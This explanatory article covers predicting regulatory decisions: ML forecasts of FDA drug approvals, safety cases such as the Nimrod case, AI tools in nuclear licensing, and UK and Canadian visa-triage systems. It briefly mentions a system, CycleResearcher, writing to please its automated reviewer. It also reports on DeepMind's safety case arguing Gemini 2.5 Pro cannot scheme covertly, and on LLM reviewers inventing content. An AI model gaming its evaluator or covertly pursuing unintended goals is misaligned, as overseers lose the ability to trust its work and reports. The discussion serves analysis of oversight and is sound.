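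## Forecasting drug approvals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks results more closely than CycleResearcher's reviewer could. Drug companies must submit the underlying trial data, and FDA statisticians often rerun the analyses. Outsiders who forecast approvals rarely have those data and rely mostly on public records of trials and companies. Many of their models also predict something other than the FDA's decision.

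### How the FDA decides

A company normally tests a drug on people in three phases. Phase 1 trials look for a safe dose in a small group, phase 2 trials look for early signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials measure its benefits and harms in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then applies to the FDA for approval to sell the drug for a particular disease. Reviewers judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks for those patients, so they may accept side effects in a cancer drug that they would reject in a headache pill. They also check that the company can manufacture the drug reliably.

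If the FDA decides not to approve an application in its current form, it sends a complete response letter. The letter describes the deficiencies and may recommend ways to fix them, according to the FDA's database page, *Complete Response Letters*. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, cites an estimate that 37% of drugs and biologics received one in the 2018–2022 funding cycle. Many companies fix the problems and win approval later.

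### The MIT models

The best-known forecasting study is *Machine Learning with Statistical Imputation for Predicting Drug Approvals*, by Lo, Siah and Wong at MIT (2017; journal version 2019). It used data from two commercial databases, covering 2003 to 2015, on thousands of drugs, each paired with a disease it was meant to treat. The data included more than 140 features of the drugs and their trials.

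Many records were incomplete. Researchers often delete such records, but according to MIT Sloan's *Using data science to forecast clinical trial outcomes* (2019), this distorts the data because companies report selectively. Lo and colleagues estimated the missing values instead. *Automatically Labeling Clinical Trial Outcomes* (2024) reports that they used k-nearest-neighbor imputation, which fills each gap using the most similar records that contain the value. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data.

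Imputation, which fills in missing values from similar records, works well if the rest of a record predicts those values well. But if companies withhold disappointing results, the similar records with published results will tend to have better results than the incomplete ones, and the estimates will be too favorable.

| Forecast | AUC | Whose decisions settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A phase 2 drug enters phase 3 | 0.74 | The company's |
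| A phase 2 drug wins approval | 0.78 | The company's, then a regulator's |
| A phase 3 drug wins approval | 0.81 | The company's, then a regulator's |

The first figure comes from *Machine-learning models for predicting drug approvals and clinical-phase transitions* (2017), a thesis by Siah, one of the three. The most useful inputs included the trials' results, their status (such as completed or terminated), how many patients they enrolled, whether the drug was already approved for another disease, and the sponsor's track record. Most of these could predict approval for more than one reason.

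| Input | What it may indicate about the drug | Why else it may predict approval |
|---|---|---|
| Trial result | Whether the drug worked | Companies may publish good results more readily |
| Trial status | A trial may stop because the drug fails or causes harm | A company may stop a trial to save money |
| Enrollment | Larger trials give more reliable evidence | Companies spend more on drugs they already favor |
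| Earlier approval | Its safety is better known | The company and the regulator already know the file |
| Sponsor's track record | The sponsor may be good at choosing drugs and running trials | It may have more money, write better applications or enjoy more trust |

The sponsor's record is the hardest input to interpret, because a sponsor can affect the outcome in ways unrelated to its drug. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* followed 814 FDA approvals of drugs for rare diseases and found that 33% had no matching authorization in the European Union. The odds of European authorization for drugs from small and medium-sized companies were less than half those for drugs from large companies. This may be partly because some companies saw too little profit in launching in Europe. A model trained on European outcomes could therefore predict a lower chance of authorization for a small company's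 drug even if no regulator had found fault with it.

### The Novartis challenge

The drug company Novartis later invited its staff to improve on the MIT model. *Predicting drug approvals* (Siah, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) describes the roughly 3,000 models that more than 50 teams submitted. The teams had to predict from phase 2 data whether a drug would win approval. They trained their models on cases settled before 2016 and tested them on 1,998 later ones, 9.3% of which ended in approval.

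The winning team reached an AUC of 0.88 and the runner-up 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the MIT model retrained on the same data. If the scores of approved and failed drugs follow bell curves of equal width, about 49% of the drugs in the winner's top-scoring tenth would gain approval, compared with 33% for the MIT model.

Some of that improvement would disappear in practice. The data stopped in early 2019, and drugs fail sooner than they win approval, so almost every recent case with a known outcome was a failure. Only 1.8% of trials completed after 2018 had led to approval. Both teams noticed this and lowered their predictions for those trials. If a fifth of the test cases were that recent, a program that used only whether a case was recent would have an AUC of about 0.59.

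There was also leakage, because some predictors could reflect a company's decision to abandon a drug. The winning team found that a drug was likely to fail if it had no international nonproprietary name, the generic name that a company requests for a drug it is developing. A company that has given up on a drug has no reason to request one. One of the team's strongest predictors was the size of the phase 2 program compared with others for the same disease, but some programs were small because the company had stopped after the first trial. Evidence that a company has already given up on a drug can't help it decide whether to pay for phase 3. Siah and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

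The participants also pointed out that the data lacked much of what such a company would look at, including detailed safety and efficacy results and whether the drug's mechanism was biologically plausible.

### Companies' decisions and the regulator's verdict

The challenge counted a drug as a failure if its development had lapsed or been suspended or terminated, and as a success if any country had approved it. That gave 796 successes and 6,105 failures. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), a paper on AI forecasting, puts the FDA's approval rate on decision day in 2026 at about 85%. At that rate, 796 approvals would imply about 140 refusals, or 2% of the failures. Companies would have abandoned nearly all the other failed drugs without a regulator refusing them.

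A model that perfectly predicted companies' drug submissions, but had no information about how regulators judge them, would then have an AUC of about 0.99. The MIT and Novartis scores are therefore very weak evidence of whether anyone can predict a regulator's decision.

Descriptions of this research often blur the difference between predicting approval and predicting other outcomes. MIT's press release calls the approval forecasts predictions of "clinical trial outcomes". *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) lists the MIT score for approval beside the scores of models that predict other things, in some cases only whether a drug will enter the next phase. *DrugReasoner* (2026), a language model that sorts molecules into approved and unapproved, is even further from predicting the regulator's decision. According to its paper,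 the model compares a molecule's features with those of similar approved and unapproved molecules. But the FDA approves a drug for a particular use, and the molecule is the same whatever condition it is tested against.

Predicting a trial's result is not enough to predict approval, because the FDA can decline a drug after a successful trial. In April 2026 it declined Grace Therapeutics' drug for bleeding around the brain despite a positive trial. BioWorld reports that the reasons were manufacturing and nonclinical deficiencies rather than doubts about safety or efficacy. The FDA's standards can also shift. In January it declined Atara Biotherapeutics' cell therapy for a second time, and BioWorld quotes the company's complaint that the agency had previously accepted its single trial as sufficient.

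*Evolving with Open Worlds* includes a forecast of the verdict alone. On September 24, 2026, two days before the FDA's deadline, a team of AI agents estimated the chance that the agency would approve zilurgisertib, a drug for a rare disease that turns soft tissue into bone. The agents started from the 85% approval rate, then considered the trial results and an earlier drug for the same disease, which the FDA had approved on weaker evidence. One estimate was 62% for approval, 34% for a refusal letter and 4% for an extension.

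The agents then considered the company's silence, which they judged 85% likely by that point if the FDA was going to approve the drug and 95% likely if it was going to refuse. They therefore lowered their estimate of the chance of approval to 59%. The size of the drug's effect is evidence of its merit, the earlier approval is mostly evidence of what the FDA accepts, and the silence is evidence only of what the FDA will decide. An investor has good reason to use all three, but an FDA reviewer should ignore the silence.

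### The published refusal letters

Until 2025, forecasters seldom knew why the FDA had declined to approve a drug. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* (2026) cites a 2015 study in which FDA researchers compared 61 of the agency's rejection letters with the companies' press releases. The press releases mentioned only 93 of the 687 reasons given in the letters. Databases compiled from press releases would have the same gaps, and the ones MIT used were partly compiled that way.

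In July 2025 the FDA published about 200 complete response letters, all for drugs it had later approved. *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) reports that it added 89 in September, the first for applications that were still pending or had been withdrawn. The FDA paused new releases in April 2026 and resumed them in July. By November it appeared to have paused them again (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

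One online project has trained a model on these letters to predict which drugs will eventually win approval, and reports 72% accuracy. About 69% of the letters belong to approved drugs, so on a test set with the same mix, always guessing approval would do nearly as well. The project's *Technical Documentation* shows that the letters for approved drugs date from 2020 to 2024 and the others from 2024 to 2025. If the FDA changed how it words its letters over those years, the model could treat the newer wording as a sign of failure. Some of the drugs not yet approved may also win approval once their makers have had time to reapply.

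The letters may be more useful for improving training labels. If a model's training data recorded that the FDA had declined to approve a drug because of problems at its factory, the model would not have to treat the refusal as evidence that the drug doesn't work.

### What happens after approval

Unlike a court ruling, a drug approval can be judged by how the drug performs afterward. In 2017 Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs that the FDA had approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them (32%), the FDA or the manufacturer later took a significant safety action. Most of the actions were boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a US label) or public safety alerts, and only three drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons. The first action typically came about four years after approval.

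A safety action after approval, such as a new warning, does not prove that the approval was a mistake, since the drug may still do more good than harm. Whether the FDA acts also depends on how many people take the drug and on the agency's later judgment, so a model trained to predict safety actions is still partly predicting FDA decisions. Withdrawals are clearer evidence of a mistaken approval, but they are far too rare to train a model on.

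Under accelerated approval, the FDA approves a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumor shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011. A larger trial published in 2019 found no benefit, but the FDA did not withdraw the approval until 2023.

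In 2024 Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs with at least five years of follow-up. Companies had withdrawn 10, and the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval. But confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20. A model that treated conversion as proof of benefit would therefore count at least nine approvals as successes without such evidence.

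Most approvals never get such a test. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that most adult cancer drug approvals over the past two decades were regular approvals for additional uses, based on surrogate endpoints. In *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, Hilzenrath (2026) found from FDA records that many of the further studies the agency asks for are late or overdue.

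The FDA has also been approving drugs on the basis of fewer studies. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the number of supporting studies declined steadily from 2016 to 2024, and that since 2017 the most common number has been one. A model trained on older decisions may therefore underestimate the chance that a drug with few supporting studies will be approved. Because less evidence is available at approval, later results also matter more for judging whether the decision was right.

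Companies usually stop their trials of a drug after it is refused, so refused drugs rarely produce later results. This is a severe case of selective labels. If the company reapplies and wins approval, the later results are for a drug with new data behind it, and sometimes a new dose or factory. The main exceptions are drugs that other countries approve. The FDA's Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide in the early 1960s while it was on sale in Europe, where it caused birth defects in thousands of children. The harm in Europe showed that she was right, but few refusals can be judged so clearly.

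### Influences other than the evidence

If politics, lobbying or deadlines affect the FDA's decisions, a system trained to predict those decisions may learn the effects too. RAPS's *Study highlights difficulty of measuring non-clinical factors* (2026) reports research suggesting that such influence is hard to measure. One obstacle is that the FDA decides collectively, which rules out the kind of comparison used in the New York bail study. Another is that outside pressure tends to be strongest where patients have few other treatments, and the lack of treatments is also a legitimate reason to accept more risk.

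RAPS reported in October 2026 that at some FDA advisory committee meetings, more than half of the patient and consumer representatives had connections to groups with industry ties. If the drugs discussed at those meetings were approved more often, the representatives might have swayed the decisions, or companies might fund patient groups mainly for diseases where they have a promising drug.

Labels based on what happened after approval can help identify poor decisions. Downing and colleagues found that drugs approved close to the FDA's review deadline had more safety actions later, which could mean that time pressure led to worse decisions. But reviewers may also take longest over the riskiest drugs, which would produce the same pattern.

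### Investors, companies and the FDA's own AI

An investor mainly needs to know whether a drug will reach the market. For that purpose, approval is the right outcome to predict, and a sponsor's track record is a fair input even if it reflects only money or reputation. A company can use the same forecast when deciding whether to pay for a phase 3 trial, but the model learned largely from other companies' decisions to stop developing drugs. If many companies drop drugs with low scores, those drugs will be labeled failures in the next training set, whether or not they would have worked.

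Companies may also want to predict the FDA's objections before they apply. *A Technical Framework for Predicting Regulatory Deficiencies* (2026) proposes a system, not yet built, that would compare the manufacturing section of an application with past deficiencies. A company could respond to a predicted objection by running a missing stability test, which would improve the application, or merely by describing its existing tests more persuasively.

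Using the same forecast inside the FDA would be harder to justify. If a reviewer relied on the sponsor's record, a company's past approvals would help it win the next one, even if its new drug was no better than a newcomer's. The reviewer also has the full trial data, which most forecasting models lack.

The FDA's known AI tools have purposes other than forecasting approvals. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes Elsa, a language model that helps staff write and summarize reports. The article also describes plans for AI agents to assist with premarket reviews, inspections and administrative work. The agency has helped fund *FDARxBench* (2026), which tests how well language models answer questions about drug labels and is not intended to replace expert judgment. FDA researchers did try machine learning for forecasting, according to *Generic Drugs* (Sutter,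 2019), but they were predicting when companies would submit generic drug applications.

None of these tools predicts whether the FDA will approve a drug. Elsa could still influence a decision if its summary of a long safety report left out an important side effect and the reviewer didn't check the original.

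## Safety cases and the people who accept them

Drug regulators sometimes learn from patients that they approved a harmful drug. The people who approve aircraft, railways and nuclear reactors get such feedback much less often, because the accidents they are trying to prevent are rare. In many of these industries, approval depends on a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for use in a given setting.

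The argument in a safety case starts from a broad claim, such as that a pump is safe for hospital patients, and splits it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence, such as a test result. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. The developer writes the case, and a certification authority decides whether to accept it. Reviewers usually know less about the system than its developers do, and Yu and colleagues warn that having to search so many pages for the argument can lead them to check mainly how it is presented.

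### Acceptance as a training label

Suppose reviewers have accepted 1,000 safety cases, and 20 of them contain a serious flaw that the reviewers missed. Accidents later expose two of the 20. A model that predicts the reviewers' decisions with 100% accuracy misses all 20 flawed cases.

Switching to outcome labels barely helps, because the accident record marks only two cases as unsafe. The 998 marked as safe include 18 flawed cases where, by luck, no accident has happened yet.

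| Model | Accuracy on reviewers' decisions | Accuracy on the accident record | Flawed cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy of the reviewers | 100% | 99.8% | 0 of 20 |
| Perfect detector of flaws | 98.0% | 98.2% | 20 of 20 |

A developer who relied on either accuracy figure would choose the copy. The detector looks worse on the accident record because each of the 18 undiscovered flaws counts as a false alarm. The detector would score higher on a balanced test set, but that set could contain only four cases because there were two accidents.

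Rejected cases are also scarce, since a developer can often revise a case until the reviewer accepts it. Near misses, such as a leak that doesn't catch fire, happen more often than accidents and could provide more labels. But someone has to record them and work out which claim in the safety case each one contradicts.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refueling and ignited on a hot air duct. The government appointed the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he traced the danger to design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

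The aircraft had a safety case, which took nearly four years to produce, from 2001 to 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, acted as independent adviser.

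Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary, which describes how the safety case was accepted. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the risk of fire from the hot duct was among them. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job. The ministry's team failed to read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The team later classed the fire risk as "tolerable".

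Haddon-Cave (2017) adds in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. None of the crews or engineers at the Nimrods' base had helped write the case, and few knew it existed.

The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was a kind of outcome label, but a misleading one, because a rare accident can easily take longer than 30 years to happen. In November 2004 a hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, a near miss that the review says should have been a "wake up call".

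Anyone training a model on accepted safety cases in 2005 would have included this one as a good example. Its acceptance was little evidence of its quality, because QinetiQ had not read the reports and the ministry's team had not read them properly. All three organizations also assumed that the aircraft was safe, and a model can't average out a bias they all share. The example would even have taught the model that a safety case can be accepted with 40% of its hazards still open. A program that counted the open hazards in BAE Systems' reports would have given a better warning.

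A developer could have corrected that one label after the crash, but Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants padded them to justify their invoices, used the same repetitive format and tended to reach the conclusion the customer wanted. Auditors looked more at process than substance. Length and format are surface features that a text model can easily learn.

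An investigator who starts from a crash is likely to find faults, and the review doesn't establish how many aircraft that never crashed had equally poor safety cases. But witnesses at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had made many of the same criticisms years earlier. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of assuming safety.

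### AI tools in nuclear licensing

British nuclear operators also have to maintain safety cases. In the United States, an application to build or run a reactor includes a safety analysis report, which does a similar job. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) send the applicant formal questions about it. Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026) report in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* that NuScale Power spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labor on an application for one reactor design.

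The US government now wants the NRC to finish such reviews within 18 months. According to the American Nuclear Society's *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* (2025), national laboratories are working with technology companies on AI tools that could help.

In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory announced that it would use a Microsoft system to generate safety reports for license applications. The system was trained on successful past applications, according to Cyprus Mail's *Microsoft, US national lab tap AI to speed up nuclear power permitting* (2025). It can learn from them what an acceptable document looks like, but they contain no examples of omissions that led a regulator to refuse a license.

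Another company, Atomic Canyon, is working with Oak Ridge National Laboratory on a model based on more than 50 million pages of NRC documents. In Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025), Oak Ridge's director says AI can help regulators and builders make sure a safety analysis has no gaps.

The Department of Energy (2026) reported a test of Gordian, a tool made by the company Everstar. Gordian turned an existing safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages of NRC licensing material in one day, and it identified missing information. A team would normally need four to six weeks. An expert who checked the output compared it to a "Revision 0 document", or first draft, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). The one-day figure doesn't include checking or correcting the document.

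The team now plans to add an AI agent that reviews the drafts and a system that gives Gordian's work a confidence grade. If applicants can revise a document until the agent approves it, they may write for the agent, as CycleResearcher did for its automated reviewer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can also manipulate numerical measures of confidence in a safety case to create "an illusion of rigor".

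*Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* describes how NRC staff are testing the agency's own language-model tool, SimplifAI, on applications to raise a reactor's maximum power. The tool can compare an application with precedents and check it against the NRC's past questions. Nakanishi, the paper's author and a branch chief at the NRC, stresses that it supports professional judgment and does not replace it. His staff are also asking which past questions are still necessary, which is a sensible precaution because the tool could otherwise keep outdated ones in use. The tool also can't find new problems by checking applications against old questions.

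Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation published joint principles on AI with the American and Canadian regulators in 2024. The principles mostly concern AI used in nuclear facilities and call for more caution where a failure would do more harm or where the AI acts with less human control.

### Predicting a nuclear regulator's questions

Nobody appears to have published a model trained to predict which questions a nuclear regulator will ask, or whether a regulator will accept a safety case. Lacich's *AI For Permitting* describes a plan for human experts at Idaho National Laboratory to check AI-generated documents and "mimic the questions of regulators".

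Dave and colleagues have built a pilot in which AI agents play both the regulator and the applicant. In a mock review of fault-detection software, the regulator's agent asked twice for evidence that the software had been properly tested. It then drafted a formal question, which a person had to approve. The review was hypothetical, so there were no real Nuclear Regulatory Commission questions to compare with the agent's.

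They project that such a system would cut the cost of a review by 50–77%. As evidence, they report that 95% of the 1,236 licensing documents they analyzed had no "blocking issue". But their examples of blocking issues are delays such as waiting for NRC guidance or a supplier's data. A question that took the applicant months of new analysis to answer could still count as unblocked, so the 95% doesn't show how much of the work AI agents could do.

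For a more informative test, researchers could use public records to give a model an old application as first submitted, then compare the questions it generates with those the NRC sent. Past questions are more detailed labels than acceptance decisions because they identify particular weaknesses, but they cover only the weaknesses that reviewers noticed. The Nimrod Review criticized QinetiQ for failing to ask any intelligent questions at the key handover meetings, and a model that perfectly predicted QinetiQ's questions would have produced no intelligent ones either.

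### The dispute over AI drafting

Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, argue that drafting tools defeat the purpose of licensing, which they say is to reason about a plant's safety, explore trade-offs between designs and communicate why the plant is safe. They argue that AI-generated documents do none of this, and that even a tiny mistake could have catastrophic consequences. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the federal government to prohibit generative AI in nuclear permitting.

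Supporters of the tools reply that experts still design the plant and check the documents, while AI makes the paperwork faster and more consistent. Consistency matters in an application that many people write over several years. If two chapters give different figures for the reactor's power, the regulator has to ask which is right.

The objection is strongest when a tool writes the safety argument itself. It is weaker when a tool lists missing information or reformats an analysis that engineers have already done, as in the Everstar test. People can also produce a safety case without AI and still not think much about safety. The Nimrod review says the ministry's team "outsourced its thinking". But that safety case took years and cost hundreds of thousands of pounds, and AI could make such documents far cheaper to produce.

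Error rates would help settle the dispute, particularly the number of mistakes left in AI and human drafts after experts have checked them. Lacich's slides list measuring error rates as a goal, but the Department of Energy's announcement of the Everstar test doesn't report any error rates.

### Safety cases for advanced AI models

AI developers have started to write safety cases for their own models. They generally also decide whether a case is good enough to release the model, although outsiders review some of the documents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed risk reports by Anthropic. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

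DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The model would need the stealth of a highly skilled person and enough awareness of its own situation to do so. DeepMind's tests suggested that it lacked these abilities.

Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case and found important gaps. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. As a counterexample, Barrett and colleagues cite the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers without any deception. Their other main example, a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, is weaker because the loss fell below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. They also judged the test results to be only weak evidence that Gemini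 lacked the two abilities in real use.

Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release the model or had written it purely as research, so even this prominent case has no clear decision label. Only a handful of comparable documents are public, far too few to train a decision predictor. They may also go out of date quickly, because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that DeepMind said the model lacked.

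### Language models as assessors

Yu and colleagues had four language models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, write 960 reviews of four published cases for more conventional systems, three about safety and one about security. DeepSeek-R1 noticed that the case for a drug infusion pump claimed to have dealt with the risk of overinfusion but gave no evidence. Reliably spotting such gaps would have been useful in reviewing the Nimrod safety case.

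But all four models sometimes made things up, for example by referring to parts of a case that did not exist. Their ratings agreed with each other about as often as they would by chance. Developers keep most safety cases confidential, so the researchers had no correct reviews to compare with the models' output, and one researcher graded the output by hand. Newer models may well do better, but testing them would run into the same problem.

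Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, came closest to training a predictor of safety reviewers. Their model rates defeaters, which are individual objections to a safety case. GPT-4 had written 172 objections to the safety cases for a car's cruise control and for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider, and two people had rated parts of each from 0 to 2. Their ratings of the reasons given for the cruise-control objections agreed 56% of the time, slightly less than the 57% expected by chance.

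The researchers trained their model on 74 objections, nearly all of which the two reviewers had rated alike, and tested it mainly on 92 that the reviewers had rated differently. The researchers describe the model's assessments as objective and report an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. But the model gave the top rating 92% of the time, compared with 55% and 68% for the two reviewers. Its F1 score is barely better than the 0.83 averaged by the simplest model in the study, whose scores match those of a program that always gives the top rating.

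Rohlinger and colleagues also found that their model usually agreed with each reviewer more than the reviewers agreed with each other. That comparison means little, because they had chosen the test objections because the reviewers disagreed about them. On three of the four relevant measures, random ratings would be expected to agree with a reviewer more than the other reviewer did.

A better test would be to plant known flaws in sound safety cases and count how many each reviewer, human or AI, finds. Researchers would not have to wait for accidents or rely on agreement among reviewers. However, planted flaws might be easier to find than real ones, because the engineers who know the system best have already missed the real ones.

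## Predictions given to visa officers and judges

Some visa officers and judges receive a prediction of their own decision, which reviewers of safety cases seldom do. Britain's Home Office gave each visa application a risk rating until 2020. Canada has used software to sort visitor visa applications since 2018, and Chinese courts have software that flags judgments that differ from those in similar cases. A person makes the final decision in all three systems, so the effect of a prediction depends largely on how that person responds to it.

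### Britain's red, amber and green ratings

The Home Office introduced a "streaming tool" in 2015 that rated each application green (low risk), amber (medium) or red (high). David Bolt, then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, describes it in *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (2020) as an Access database that scored factors such as the applicant's nationality, occupation, sponsor, age and travel history. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020) compares the tool to reinforcement learning, but it seems to have been a scoring table that staff revised as new data came in.

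The tool drew on both outcome labels, which record what visitors did, and decision labels, which record what officers decided. Enforcement officials supplied a year's data on immigration abuses, such as breaches of visa conditions, and the tool applied these data to groups of similar applicants. Internal guidance also listed "Previous Refusals", a decision label, among the tool's building blocks.

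Refusals could also count against a whole nationality. British law generally forbids officials to discriminate by nationality, but a minister can authorize closer scrutiny of applicants from listed countries. According to the UK Government's *Equality (Transit Visa, Entry Clearance …) Authorisation* (2011), a nationality could go on the list if, in any of the previous three months, it had more than 150 visa refusals, other adverse decisions or breaches, and more than 50 of these for every 1,000 people admitted. If everyone who got a visa was admitted, a refusal rate of about 5% would be enough to list a nationality with many applicants, even if none of its visitors had broken a rule.

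According to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2015), a new authorization replaced this one in February 2015, with a list that the Home Office was to review every quarter. UK Human Rights Blog reports that refusals still counted under the later rules, though the thresholds may have changed.

### How officers treated each color

ICIBI's 2017 report *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* warned that the ratings could become "a de facto decision-making tool". The inspectors' reports give several sets of figures on how often officers granted visas.

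| Applications | Green granted | Amber granted | Red granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors, Croydon office, early 2017 | Over 96% | Over 80% | Nearly 50% |
| Indian applications, 2018 internal review | – | 88% | 65% |
| African visitors, Croydon office, 2019 | 99.5% | – | 55% |

Officers clearly didn't refuse red applications automatically. Bolt's inspectors were less sure that officers considered every green application on its merits.

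The office's rules made it easier to agree with the rating. An officer who wanted to grant a red application, or refuse a green one without any adverse information, needed a manager's approval. Officers also had little time to justify disagreeing. The benchmark at Croydon was 75 visitor applications a day, and in one month officers in Istanbul averaged 137 a day, or just over three minutes per application.

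In two months, Croydon had more than 3,600 decisions that departed from the rating and only five managers to check them, or about 17 per manager per working day. Managers did not have to check green applications that officers had granted, although these made up the majority of all applications, so they were unlikely to find out if an officer wrongly approved one.

At every office Bolt's team visited, some staff worried about overreliance on the tool and a loss of skill in judging risk. *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) quotes a manager who recalled that "red was refuse and green was issue". This exaggerates how often red applications were refused, since officers granted about half of them.

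The gap in grant rates doesn't show how much the ratings influenced officers, because a tool that identified weak applications but had no influence would produce a similar gap. The Home Office could have compared applications that scored just above and just below the cutoff for red. Those applications would have been nearly alike, so a sharp drop in grants at the cutoff would have suggested that the rating itself was causing refusals.

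### What was documented and what was alleged

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, a nonprofit that challenges harmful uses of technology, brought a legal case against the Home Office in 2020. According to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), JCWI argued that the tool created a feedback loop in which applicants with "suspect" nationalities were more likely to be refused, and the Home Office then used those refusals to justify keeping the nationalities on its list.

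| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Nationality affected the ratings | Inspectors documented it and the Home Office confirmed it |
| Refusals helped put nationalities on the list | The 2011 rules state it, and UK Human Rights Blog reports it for the later rules |
| Applicants from listed countries automatically got a red rating | Foxglove alleged it, but the list was secret |
| Red ratings caused refusals | The challengers alleged it, and inspectors warned of the risk but did not measure it |
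| The tool broke equality law | The challengers alleged it, the Home Office denied it and no court ruled on it |

The second claim is enough to show that refusals could keep a nationality on the list. Officers refused about half of red applications, roughly ten times the rate the 2011 rules required for listing. But the feedback loop is complete only if the ratings caused some of those refusals. If officers would have refused the same people anyway, the list only reflected their judgment, which may or may not have been fair.

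According to Digital Freedom Fund (2020), which helped pay for the case, the Home Office had maintained that the tool only categorized applications and that caseworkers made the decisions. In a letter of August 3, 2020, the department agreed to stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon "racist visa algorithm"* (2020) quotes the department's promise to assess the new process for effects on equality and data protection. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* calls the case the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm, although the case ended before a hearing.

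The first replacement did not use nationality. Staff classed an application as "non-complex" if it met at least three of four conditions, such as a stay of less than a month or a trip costing no more than a tenth of the applicant's income. In October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination. Neal reports that a nationality can now qualify for the list through asylum claims or through refusals under two rules on false information and deception.

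This test is narrower than the old one, but officers find more forged documents when they look harder, so a nationality that gets more checks will tend to have more recorded deception. Under the new system, Croydon's staff identified 80 to 100 forgeries in one week, notably more than before. Those forgeries were presumably real, but officers would have missed similar ones in applications they didn't check.

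Neal's inspectors also sampled decisions made under the new system. In 81% they saw no evidence that the classification had influenced the officer. In the other 19% the officer had written in the case notes that it had been taken into account, in what staff described as standard wording. Case notes are a poor way to detect influence that officers may not be aware of.

### Canada's automatic approvals

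Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began using machine learning to triage visa applications with online visitor applications from China, according to its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*. *Using Machine Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) reports that IRCC had three systems by 2020, including one for India. In January 2022, IRCC extended the approach to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada.

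The system combines rules that officers wrote with rules that machine learning derived from officers' past decisions. An applicant must be eligible, which includes showing that they will leave when the visit ends, and admissible, which depends on matters such as criminal records and security. According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, the system automatically approves the eligibility of routine applications. An officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision.

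According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), applicants who can qualify for a faster route include those who have had a Canadian visa approved in the past ten years. The system sorts the remaining applications by complexity, and officers assess both eligibility and admissibility. The government's main defense is that only an officer can refuse an application, and that the system "never refuses or recommends refusing applications" (IRCC, 2022).

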